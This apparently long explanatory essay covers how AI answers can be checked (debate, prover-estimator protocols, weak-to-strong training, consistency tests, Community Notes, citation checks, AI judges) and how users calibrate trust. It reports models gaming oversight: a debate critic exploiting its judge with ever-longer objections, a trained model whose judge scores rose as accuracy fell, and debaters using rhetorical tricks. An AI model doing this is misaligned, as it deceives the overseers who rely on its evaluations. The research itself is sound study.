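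Rhetorical tricks can shift verdicts by about as much as debate improves them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as needless jargon, excessive length or a logical fallacy. This shifted judgements towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only versions that had changed the mind of at least one AI judge, so ordinary jargon probably has a smaller effect, but training a model to win debates would also select for tricks that work.

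### Questions with nothing left to look up

In the experiment with the science-fiction stories, the judges could not see the passage that would settle the question, but a debater could quote it to them. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage weakens when judges can read the passage themselves, so the experiment partly measured how well debaters find evidence. In mathematics, the judge lacks skill, but a good critic can still point to the faulty line.

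Suppose two models debate whether crabs are conscious. One cites the experiment in which hermit crabs weighed an electric shock against the quality of their shell. The other replies that a simple program could make the same trade-off without feeling anything. The person judging the debate can verify that both statements are true, but still has to decide which matters more. No text would settle this, and the debaters don't know the answer either. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports a rare experiment on subjective questions like this one. Because there were no right answers to count, it measured persuasiveness, and found that models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they already favoured. This may help reveal what a model believes, but it doesn't show that the belief is correct.

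People who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on whether an argument for it is any good. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, therefore rate criticisms of philosophical and political positions instead of the positions themselves. In one example, someone claims to derive a moral duty from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three expert raters gave this objection 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only reports what the aunt believes. They gave nearly full marks to a critic who found the hidden "ought" in the second premise. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 wrongly rated the strength of the first objection at 0.9.

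Newer models are better at this. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines these ratings with tests of consistency and decision theory. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of about 91, and scores have risen steadily since late 2024. According to Epoch AI, the score for the argument ratings is the correlation between the model's ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of the 1,461 arguments, and about five others rated some of them. A high score therefore means that a model judges arguments much like a small group of researchers with similar interests. That is useful if the group reasons well, but the score doesn't measure whether it does.

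### Breaking an answer into steps

A long answer is easier to judge if someone can check its parts. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They had people mark about 800,000 steps in AI solutions to math problems, and trained a checking model on those marks. When this checker chose among many attempts at each problem, it picked a correct one 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a checker trained only on whether the final answers were right.

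The parts have to be very reliable, because errors accumulate. If an argument has twenty steps and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that they all are is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Random spot checks don't help much if there is only one flaw. A reader who checks 20 steps out of 1,000 has a 2% chance of finding the one that is wrong. Debate helps because the opponent can point to the flaw, and the judge has to look only there. Forethought hopes that people could then be more sceptical of AI claims in general while still believing those backed by an argument that has been broken into steps and has survived spot checks.

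But a debater may be unable to find the flaw in its opponent's argument. After experiments with human debaters, Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so difficult that nobody can say which one is false, even when both sides know that one must be.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change the rules of debate to deal with arguments that hide an error among smaller claims. One model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, only has to give each one a probability. The prover then picks an estimate and says whether it is too high or too low. The two debate that smaller claim in the same way, until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. If neither side can find a mistake in the estimates,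 the estimator wins. A prover that has hidden an error therefore gains nothing, because the estimator can give every smaller claim a low probability and the prover can't show that any of those estimates is unreasonable.

However, some correct arguments also lose. Suppose a claim is true only if a hundred smaller claims all are, and the estimator gives each of them 99%. If they are independent, the probability that all hundred hold is only 37%, although no single estimate looks wrong. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, meaning those where small changes in the probabilities of the parts barely affect the conclusion. An argument that rests on many overlapping pieces of evidence is usually stable, while a long chain of deductions is not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should distrust unstable arguments anyway when the parts depend on fuzzy human judgement.

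This work is so far mathematical. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the authors later found and fixed the error. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes another protocol and confirms that the guarantee covers only problems that split up in a stable way. All of these protocols also assume that a person can answer the smallest questions correctly. In the crab example, one of those questions is whether the shock experiment is evidence of feeling, which the woman couldn't answer in the first place.

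### Learning from a weaker teacher

In the methods so far, a person or model inspects each answer. Another approach is to train a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor and hope that it ends up better than its teacher. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done. The result is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

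gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered two-thirds of the gap.

When GPT-4 was trained on answers from a teacher model about as capable as GPT-2, which is four years older, it performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on a range of language tasks. To get this result, the training had to be changed so that GPT-4 could keep answers it was confident about when the teacher disagreed. Without that change, GPT-4 did worse. On the task closest to a chatbot's work, predicting which of two answers people will prefer, it closed only about a tenth of the gap between the teacher's performance and its own when trained on correct answers.

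A student can beat its teacher because it already knows a great deal from reading. The labels only have to indicate which of its abilities people want, and random mistakes largely cancel out. Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur made this precise in 2024 for an idealised case in which the student's training can't fit every label:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

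where each term is an average squared difference. The student improves to the extent that it fails to imitate the teacher. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in real models, with larger gains where teacher and student knew different things.

Labellers' mistakes don't cancel out when they are consistent. If everyone who labels answers about animals is swayed by how cute the animal is, a strong student model may learn to be swayed by it too. Burns and colleagues warned that this problem could get worse because future models will be very good at predicting human errors, and a model can match the labels better by predicting what the labeller will say than by telling the truth. There are no known correct answers about crabs to compare with, so nobody could tell whether a student that disagreed with its teachers had become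 more accurate than them or had made its own mistakes.

### Looking for contradictions

Some errors show up without any outside standard. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a rent cap will pass and a 50% chance that it won't, the two add up to 110%, and at least one must be wrong. The mistake costs accuracy whatever happens. Add up the squared errors of the two forecasts:

if the cap passes: (1 − 0.60)² + (0 − 0.50)² = 0.41

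if it fails: (0 − 0.60)² + (1 − 0.50)² = 0.61

If the forecaster had said 55% and 45%, the totals would have been 0.405 and 0.605, which is better whichever way the vote goes. So a tester can prove before the vote that the first pair of forecasts is worse than the second.

Checking for contradictions works even for systems far better than any human. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr (2023) gave a superhuman chess program pairs of positions that have the same value under the rules, such as mirror images, and sometimes got very different evaluations. In those cases at least one evaluation had to be wrong, though no grandmaster could have said which. Paleka and colleagues later found that AI forecasters with fewer contradictions also tended to have better Brier scores.

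Consistency checks also work on philosophical questions. If a model gives some view about consciousness a 30% probability, it is inconsistent for it to give 40% to that view and another both being true. Cooper and colleagues have generated nearly 14,000 such checks on conceptual questions and reviewed 567 by hand. The best models still fall well short of full consistency. These checks can also reveal bias. Forethought suggests comparing a tool's answers to questions that differ only in what they imply about a topic in which its developer has a stake. If a chatbot favours strict rules for drug companies but makes excuses for AI companies in the same position, its developer should explain the difference.

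Passing a consistency test is necessary for being right but far from sufficient. One tool could give a 90% probability that crabs are conscious and a 10% probability that they aren't, and another could give the reverse. Both are consistent, but they can't both be well informed. Earlier research shows that a method can easily satisfy such a test without finding the truth. In 2022 another group led by Burns searched inside language models for patterns that gave a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one, hoping that such a pattern would reflect what the model takes to be true. It often did, and using it to answer yes-or-no questions was slightly more accurate than asking the model. A year later Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that many unrelated patterns fit the requirement equally well. When they added a random word to the end of each statement,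 the search often found a pattern that tracked that word instead.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

In Community Notes, a system on the social network X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts. X publishes a note when people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. If X chose notes by number of votes, the larger camp would decide which ones appear.

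The algorithm tries to predict each rating, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful, as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm learns all these numbers from the ratings, without anyone telling it who is on the left or the right. If two groups of people keep rating notes in opposite ways, it assigns them opposite viewpoints. It attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint, and counts only the remaining approval towards a note's helpfulness. X generally shows the note if its helpfulness is at least about 0.4.

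Take an invented case in which the overall average is 0.4, all raters are equally lenient, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. One note gets ratings from 90 people on one side, who all find it helpful, and 10 on the other, of whom two do. Its approval is 92%. To match the two groups' averages, the algorithm needs

0.4 + helpfulness + viewpoint = 1.0

0.4 + helpfulness − viewpoint = 0.2

which gives a helpfulness of only 0.2, so the note stays hidden. A second note that 85% of each side finds helpful has lower approval but a helpfulness of 0.45, and X shows it. (The real algorithm also shrinks these numbers when a note has few ratings.)

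The notes that X publishes are usually accurate, at least in medicine. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) examined 205 published notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5% entirely accurate. But more than 90% of notes are never published, according to a 2025 analysis by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas. Some of the unpublished notes are correct, but one side won't accept them.

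X has let AI programs write notes too since a pilot began in July 2025, but people still do the rating. An earlier study, *Supernotes*, provided some evidence that AI could write notes with broad appeal. Soham De and colleagues had a language model combine existing notes on a post into new versions, then picked the one that a simulated panel of diverse raters scored highest. Human participants preferred it to the best existing note about three-quarters of the time.

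That result and the algorithm both concern what people like. The algorithm measures acceptance across camps, which tracks the truth only if the camps make different mistakes and at least one of them will object to a falsehood. A false belief that both sides share gets through. In the seventeenth century, nearly all Catholics and Protestants would have rated as helpful a note saying that witches exist. AI writers add the kind of pressure described earlier, because a program that learns from its ratings can learn to phrase things so that nobody objects. Opinions about crabs may also not divide along the lines that the algorithm learned from political arguments, in which case its score would be little more than a popularity count.

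### Following the citations

Answer engines put links beside their claims so readers can check whether the sources support them. In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check the citations from four of these engines. The citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that people found more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations, possibly because answers that stayed close to their sources read less smoothly.

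Later studies found fewer failures in some tools, but failures were still common. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) checked medical answers and found that even with GPT-4o using web search, about 30% of statements were not supported by the sources it cited. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC reported that journalists had assessed some 3,000 answers about the news in 14 languages and found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of them. These models are all old now, and newer ones may do better.

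This check is much easier to automate than the others. Wu and colleagues had a language model compare each statement with its source, and its judgments matched those of a panel of doctors nearly nine times in ten. Automation helps because hardly anyone clicks on the links. The check doesn't test whether the source itself is right, though, so a claim supported by a planted page would pass. For ibuprofen, the source could be the official leaflet, which settles the matter for most purposes. But if a chatbot cites a philosopher for the claim that crabs are conscious, the check establishes only that the philosopher said so.

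### AI judging AI

People can't read millions of answers, so in practice AI models do most of this checking. Those models have to be checked too, and using another model to do it creates what philosophers call a regress, because that model also has to be checked.

Whether another round of checking helps depends on a simple balance. Suppose a share e of the answers are wrong. A checker corrects a share c of the wrong ones, but spoils a share d of the right ones by raising false objections. Afterwards the share that is wrong is

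e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × d

A checker reduces errors only if the tool's error rate, e, is larger than d / (c + d), where c is the share of wrong answers the checker corrects and d is the share of right answers it spoils. For a checker that corrects half of the mistakes and spoils one right answer in twenty, that threshold is about 9%. It would lower the error rate of a tool that is wrong 20% of the time to 14%, but raise the error rate of a tool that is wrong 5% of the time to about 7%.

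Further rounds with fresh checkers bring the first tool's errors closer to 9%, but only if the checkers make different mistakes. If every model gets the same one question in ten wrong, no number of rounds will bring the error rate below 10%. This is a concern because the most accurate models tend to make the same errors, even when they come from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes have become more similar as models have become more capable.

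In principle, a weak but trusted model could check a slightly stronger one, which could then check a stronger one still. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated how often such chains of oversight would succeed in four games. When the system at the top was 400 Elo points stronger than the trusted model, a gap at which the weaker player in chess would score about 9%, the estimated success rate was 52% in debate and at most 13.5% in the other three games. Elasky and colleagues note that all the rates fall as the system at the top gets stronger.

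Errors can compound when a model trains on the verdicts of an AI judge, because the model learns which mistakes the judge misses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging whether each solution was right. The judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers started to fall. When they added a critic that argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and it stayed near the peak. Training on the real answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed nearly half of the gap between using the weak judge alone and using the real answers.

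The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, right or wrong. The researchers had to limit its critiques to 150 words or fewer, and they think debate training probably leads to fooling the judge by default. In a hard-to-verify domain, a developer would have seen the scores rise without seeing that the critic was exploiting the judge.

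AI judges also have biases. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng (2024) found that models rated their own summaries above those of other models and people, even where human raters saw no difference in quality. GPT-4 could identify its own text 73.5% of the time, and the bias grew when the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better. Goel and colleagues found that judges also give higher marks to models that make similar mistakes to their own, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. A company that uses its old model to judge its new one is therefore likely to get inflated scores.

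Models' preference for their own answers is partly justified, because a good model's answer is often the best one. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) separated justified from unjustified preference by using questions in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming, where they could check who was right. Stronger models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified, but when they were wrong, they were more likely than weaker models to still prefer their own answer. They did this less when they reasoned at length before judging.

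## Matching trust to reliability

The person reading a tool's answer still has to decide whether to act on it, however thoroughly the developer has checked the tool, and she can trust it too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted automation too little and rejected controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See use both cases to explain what appropriate trust is in their widely cited review, *Trust in automation* (2004).

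Trust here means an attitude, and reliance means behaviour. A person trusts a tool if she expects it to help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. She may rely on a tool to save time even if she doesn't much trust it, or trust one that she has no time to use. Her trust is appropriate if it leads her to rely on the tool where it is reliable enough for her purpose, and not elsewhere.

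She may trust the tool too much overall, which leads to misuse, as on the ship, or too little, which leads to disuse, as in the paper mills. But she can get the overall level right and still fail to tell the tool's good answers from its bad ones. Lee and See describe this failure using two terms. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability, and specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. The woman with three questions would have low specificity if she believed the chatbot about crabs because it had been right about ibuprofen.

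### When an answer is worth acting on

Suppose that acting on a right answer gains G and acting on a wrong one loses L, both compared with ignoring the answer. If the chance that the answer is right is p, relying on it pays on average when

p × G > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as

p > L / (L + G)

For a friendly bet, where L and G are equal, the threshold is 50%. If a wrong answer about two medicines would do 99 times as much harm as a right one would do good, the threshold is 99%.

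Suppose a tool answers 100 questions. It is right on 95% of the 80 easy ones and 50% of the 20 hard ones, so it gets 76 + 10 = 86 right. If L is four times G, the threshold is 80%. A user who knows only the average relies on every answer, because 86% is above 80%. She gains 86 units and loses 14 × 4 = 56, which leaves 30. A user who can also spot the hard questions relies only on the answers to the easy ones. She gains 76 units and loses 4 × 4 = 16, which leaves 60. Both users know the tool's overall accuracy, so the second does better only because she can tell easy questions from hard ones.

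| What the user relies on | Net gain if L is 4 × G | Net gain if L is 9 × G |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 30 | −40 |
| No answers | 0 | 0 |
| Easy answers only | 60 | 40 |

When a wrong answer loses the user four times what a right one gains, blanket distrust is worse than blanket trust. It leaves her 60 units short of the best policy, compared with 30 for blanket trust. When a wrong answer loses nine times what a right one gains, blanket trust is worse, leaving her 80 units short compared with 40 for blanket distrust.

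The threshold applies only if she can choose not to act on the answer, and often she can't. A doctor has to give some diagnosis, and a voter has to choose a candidate or abstain. If her own judgement is right with probability q, and the gains and losses are the same whoever supplies the answer, she should use the tool whenever p is greater than q, however high the stakes. For example, even a tool that is right only 60% of the time is better than tossing a coin.

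### What readers can tell from an answer

To use either rule, a reader needs some idea of how likely an answer is to be right. The model has something like an estimate, because it computes probabilities as it writes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of that information reaches the reader.

Researchers recorded the probability that three models gave to their own answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Then 122 Americans each read one model's usual explanations for 40 of its answers, without seeing its probabilities, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Few of them knew enough to answer the academic questions unaided.

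One measure was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 50% and perfect discrimination scores 100%. The models' own probabilities scored between 75% and 78%, but the readers' estimates scored only 59% or 60%. The models' probabilities therefore contained a fair amount of information about which answers were wrong, but most of it did not reach the readers. People who thought they knew a subject well were not detectably better at judging answers about it.

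Readers also overestimated the models on the academic questions. For GPT-3.5, their estimates differed from its actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average. Part of the overestimation comes from the study's design. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, and someone used to a chatbot that is usually right had no reason to expect such a hard set. But the difficulty of the questions doesn't explain why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, which would have been a problem at any level of difficulty.

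In a further experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and the confidence they expressed. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People did respond to plain words such as "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, readers estimated more accurately how often the model was right and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, this was a reanalysis of existing responses, and no reader used a tool that worded all its answers this way.

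Better estimates of the model's reliability didn't lead to better answers, because participants who doubted the model had no reliable alternative. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. Knowing when to doubt an answer is most useful to someone who can then consult a better source, such as a pharmacist.

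All three models are long out of date, but tone was still a poor guide to accuracy in 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, researchers asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report, the chatbots were usually right and resisted well-known falsehoods. They also gave different answers on different days. England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but several chatbots gave that year on some days and 2022 on others. In September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, weeks after he had resigned. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the real problem was that the chatbots gave right and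 outdated answers in the same confident tone.

### Explanations, citations and warnings

Explanations tend to raise trust in wrong answers as well as right ones. Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that people accepted more of an AI system's recommendations, right or wrong, when it explained them. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found the same for a language model's explanations. People relied less on the model's wrong answers when they came with sources. They also relied less on them when the explanation contradicted itself, which suggests that some people were reading closely.

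Citations help mainly when people check them. Yifan Ding and colleagues (2025) found that citations increased people's trust in a chatbot's answers even when they were random, but trust fell among people who checked them. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, notes that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, and browsing records suggest that people overstate how often they do. A publisher's reputation can also lead people to trust an answer more than it deserves. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*, draws on a survey linking people's trust in an AI answer to the publishers it names.

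Stating uncertainty works better, though the wording matters. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

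A general warning that AI makes mistakes is a less precise way to adjust trust. Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson (2024) gave 400 people logic problems and estimation tasks, let them answer alone, and then showed them a language model's advice. Some saw a disclaimer, and others saw the uncertain parts highlighted or had to work out the model's answer from its reasoning. These measures reduced reliance on bad advice, but people also turned down good advice, so their reliance generally did not become more appropriate.

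The example with 100 questions shows why. Suppose L is four times G. If a warning leads the user to ignore half the answers at random, her net gain falls from 30 units to 15. If the warning instead appears on 60% of the hard questions and 10% of the easy ones, and she ignores the answers it marks, her net gain rises to 42. She gains 54 units from the 72 easy answers she still relies on and loses 12 from the 8 hard ones. Even a fairly inaccurate warning can be useful if it appears more often on bad answers than on good ones.

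Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues tested a warning of this kind in 2023. People who used an AI search tool to compare cars worked faster than people who used ordinary search, but they often accepted the tool's mistakes. Colouring parts of the answer according to the model's confidence helped them notice those mistakes. Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer, for instance by having them make their own decision first. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such designs made people rely less on wrong advice, and that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. A company that follows its users' ratings would therefore tend to remove those designs.

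### Trust and accuracy on the news

BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), cited earlier, is one of the largest international tests of how chatbots answer questions about the news. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

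That figure covers the five kinds of problem the journalists looked for: inaccuracy, poor sourcing, opinion presented as fact, editorial comment that the source did not contain, and missing context. An answer with every fact right could therefore fail because its links did not support it. Sourcing was the most common problem, and Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, three times the rate of any other assistant. Counting only accuracy problems, including misquotation, the overall figure was 20%, and the four assistants were within a few points of each other.

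Parts of the design may have made the assistants look worse than they would in ordinary use. Each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most users never ask for. The judges also worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers. But they knew the subjects well and could catch errors that an ordinary reader would miss.

The differences between questions are more useful than the average. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar and 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Answers were worse where the news was changing quickly or where the assistant had to separate fact from opinion. Readers can often recognise such questions themselves, but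 they can't rely on the assistant to decline them, since the four assistants refused only 17 of the 3,113 questions the broadcasters asked in all.

A separate BBC survey found that just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. Complete trust is too much when one in five of the assistants' answers contains a serious inaccuracy. The survey and the error rate are only roughly comparable, though, because summarising a document the user supplies is easier than answering a question about this morning's news.

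The assistants may have improved since. Among answers judged by the BBC alone, the share with a significant problem had already fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months. Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości* (2026) reports that a Polish research body repeated the international study and presented similar results in January 2026. The EBU had hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still quoting the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

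Two tests around the American midterm elections of November 2026 gave very different results. Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers about the elections. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good found a clear factual error in 5.1%. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) notes that the news agency AFP, which publicised Forum AI's figure, did not report how many questions the company had asked or how it had scored the answers. The definition of an error also matters within a single study, since counting misleading claims as well as clear errors raises the non-profit's figure from 5.1% to 10.9%, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

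On how to vote, 13.9% of the answers in the non-profit's test were outdated or inaccurate, so about 86% were right, as in the invented example. The threshold for trusting an answer is much higher here, though, because a mistake can do more harm and checking is easy. Gemini gave 3 November as the last day to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, but the deadline was a week earlier. A voter who believed it would have lost her chance to vote by post, and checking the official website would have taken her a minute. Accuracy also varied by chatbot. NPR reports that Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one voting question in three and ChatGPT on one in ten. Anthropic objected that part of the test ran through a programming interface where some of Claude's safeguards may have been off. The non-profit said it had compared the two routes and found similar results.

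A survey cited by AFP found that two in five Americans had used AI tools to look for election information, and that 40% trusted them on when, where and how to vote. On these figures, the 60% who didn't trust them had the better policy on such questions.

### Ignoring better advice

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes another test, in which NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots and search engines about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. AI summaries above search results did worse. On these stories, someone who gave up chatbots out of caution and went back to searching would have been exposed to more falsehoods.

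People were rejecting good advice from machines long before chatbots existed. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about health and behaviour with those of simple statistical rules. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly better in at most 16% of the studies. Many professionals still preferred their own judgement.

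Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this tendency algorithm aversion in 2015. In most of their experiments, people used application data to predict how well business students would do, and could earn money by betting on either their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same kind of mistake. In later experiments, the researchers let people adjust the model's forecasts slightly. Many more then chose to use it, and they earned more as a result.

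Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This is consistent with the evidence of aversion if people start out trusting algorithms and turn against them after seeing an error. Logg's team also found that professionals who made forecasts about national security gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

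Doctors have made the same mistake with AI. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, hardly better than the 74% of those with ordinary reference sources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers had written careful prompts for the model, while the doctors had to write their own, so overruling good advice explains only part of that gap. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) came closer to isolating this effect by showing radiologists an AI system's predictions directly. The predictions were more accurate than almost two-thirds of the radiologists, but seeing them did not improve diagnoses on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

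Distrust also does harm that is hard to see. A journalist can report that a chatbot gave a voter the wrong deadline, but when a doctor dismisses an AI tool's correct suggestion and the patient gets worse, it looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis. Public discussion is therefore likely to contain more stories of excessive trust than of excessive distrust, whichever does more damage.

General suspicion may not protect people from bad advice. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a test of complacency about automation noticed 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low noticed 18.7%. This was a single result under one set of conditions, but it fits other research in which trusting people were no more gullible than others and, in one study, were better at judging who deserved trust.

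### Choosing between experts without being one

A user who can't test an AI tool herself is in the position of the novice in Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), who hears two experts disagree about something she doesn't understand. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records. AI tools differ from human experts on all five.

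A novice usually can't judge an expert's arguments directly, because they rest on claims she can't check. Goldman suggests that she can still notice when one expert answers objections quickly and smoothly while the other struggles. This is weak evidence even with human experts, since some are just good talkers. It is almost useless with a chatbot, because a language model can produce a fluent rebuttal to almost anything, including its own previous answer. Arguments are more informative when an equally skilled opponent attacks them, as in some of the debate experiments.

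As with copies of a single source, agreement adds nothing when the other experts simply follow the first. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Suppose a chatbot's answer is 80% likely to be right, which is odds of 4 to 1. A second chatbot agrees with 95% of the first one's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If it agrees this time, the odds become

4 × 0.95 / 0.60 ≈ 6.3

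or about 86%. A pharmacist who also agrees with 95% of the right answers but only 10% of the wrong ones would raise the odds to 38, or about 97%. These figures are invented, but the contrast reflects how often chatbots make the same mistakes.

Credentials include degrees, licences and the assessments of other experts. The nearest equivalents for AI tools are exam results, leaderboards and audits. A doctor who has passed a licensing exam has normally also spent years with patients, so her pass is evidence of skills that the exam doesn't test. A model can pass the same exam without any of those skills. Developers also often report their own models' results. Campbell Brown, who runs Forum AI, said that AI companies grade their own homework, according to Infobae. Her company stands to gain from that argument, but it fairly describes many published scores.

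When an expert's interests are known, there can be strong evidence of bias. Mark Friedberg and colleagues found in 1999 that 5% of company-sponsored studies of the costs and benefits of cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those with non-profit funding. A user can be similarly suspicious of a chatbot when it discusses its owner's products or the regulation of AI. Asking a rival's chatbot about regulation won't help her much, because the rival has the same interest. She also can't see the biases that come from training, which may have nothing to do with money.

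Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can judge today may become one that anybody can check. For example, a novice who can't follow the calculations behind a predicted eclipse can still see whether it happens. AI tools have an advantage over human experts because their track records are easier to build. A chatbot can answer ten thousand test questions in an afternoon, which no pharmacist would agree to do, and testers can repeat the test the next week. They need to repeat it because a record applies only to one version of a tool with one set of instructions, and a company can change either overnight.

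For the ibuprofen question, the woman could in principle know more about the chatbot's reliability than about her pharmacist's. But for the crab question she has no track record, meaningful credential or independent agreement to go on, only an argument she can't fully assess and a guess about the tool's biases.

### Matching public trust to an unknown reliability

Lee and See cite the observation that people trust engineers they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the profession. Similarly, most people will never study an AI tool's test results, so their trust will match the tool's reliability only if they can depend on somebody who has.

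Evaluators would need to publish accuracy results by type of question and by version, because a user who knows only that a tool is right 86% of the time can't tell which kinds of question it answers reliably. They would also need to repeat the tests often enough to catch changes. The results would have to appear next to each answer, where people decide whether to trust it, and users would need to see them early, because first impressions may be hard to change.

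Estimates of reliability would not have to be exact. If testing shows that a tool is right between 60% and 90% of the time on some kind of question, anyone who requires less than 60% accuracy can rely on it and anyone who requires more than 90% should not, so only people whose requirements fall in between need to know more.

People would also have to believe the evaluators. Forethought suggests that organisations with different political affiliations could each check an AI system, so that more people would have an evaluator they trust. These organisations could also train their own truth-seeking systems and compare the conclusions. Agreement between rivals would reassure the public more than one official verdict, but agreement between their systems would be weaker evidence if the systems were trained on much of the same text.

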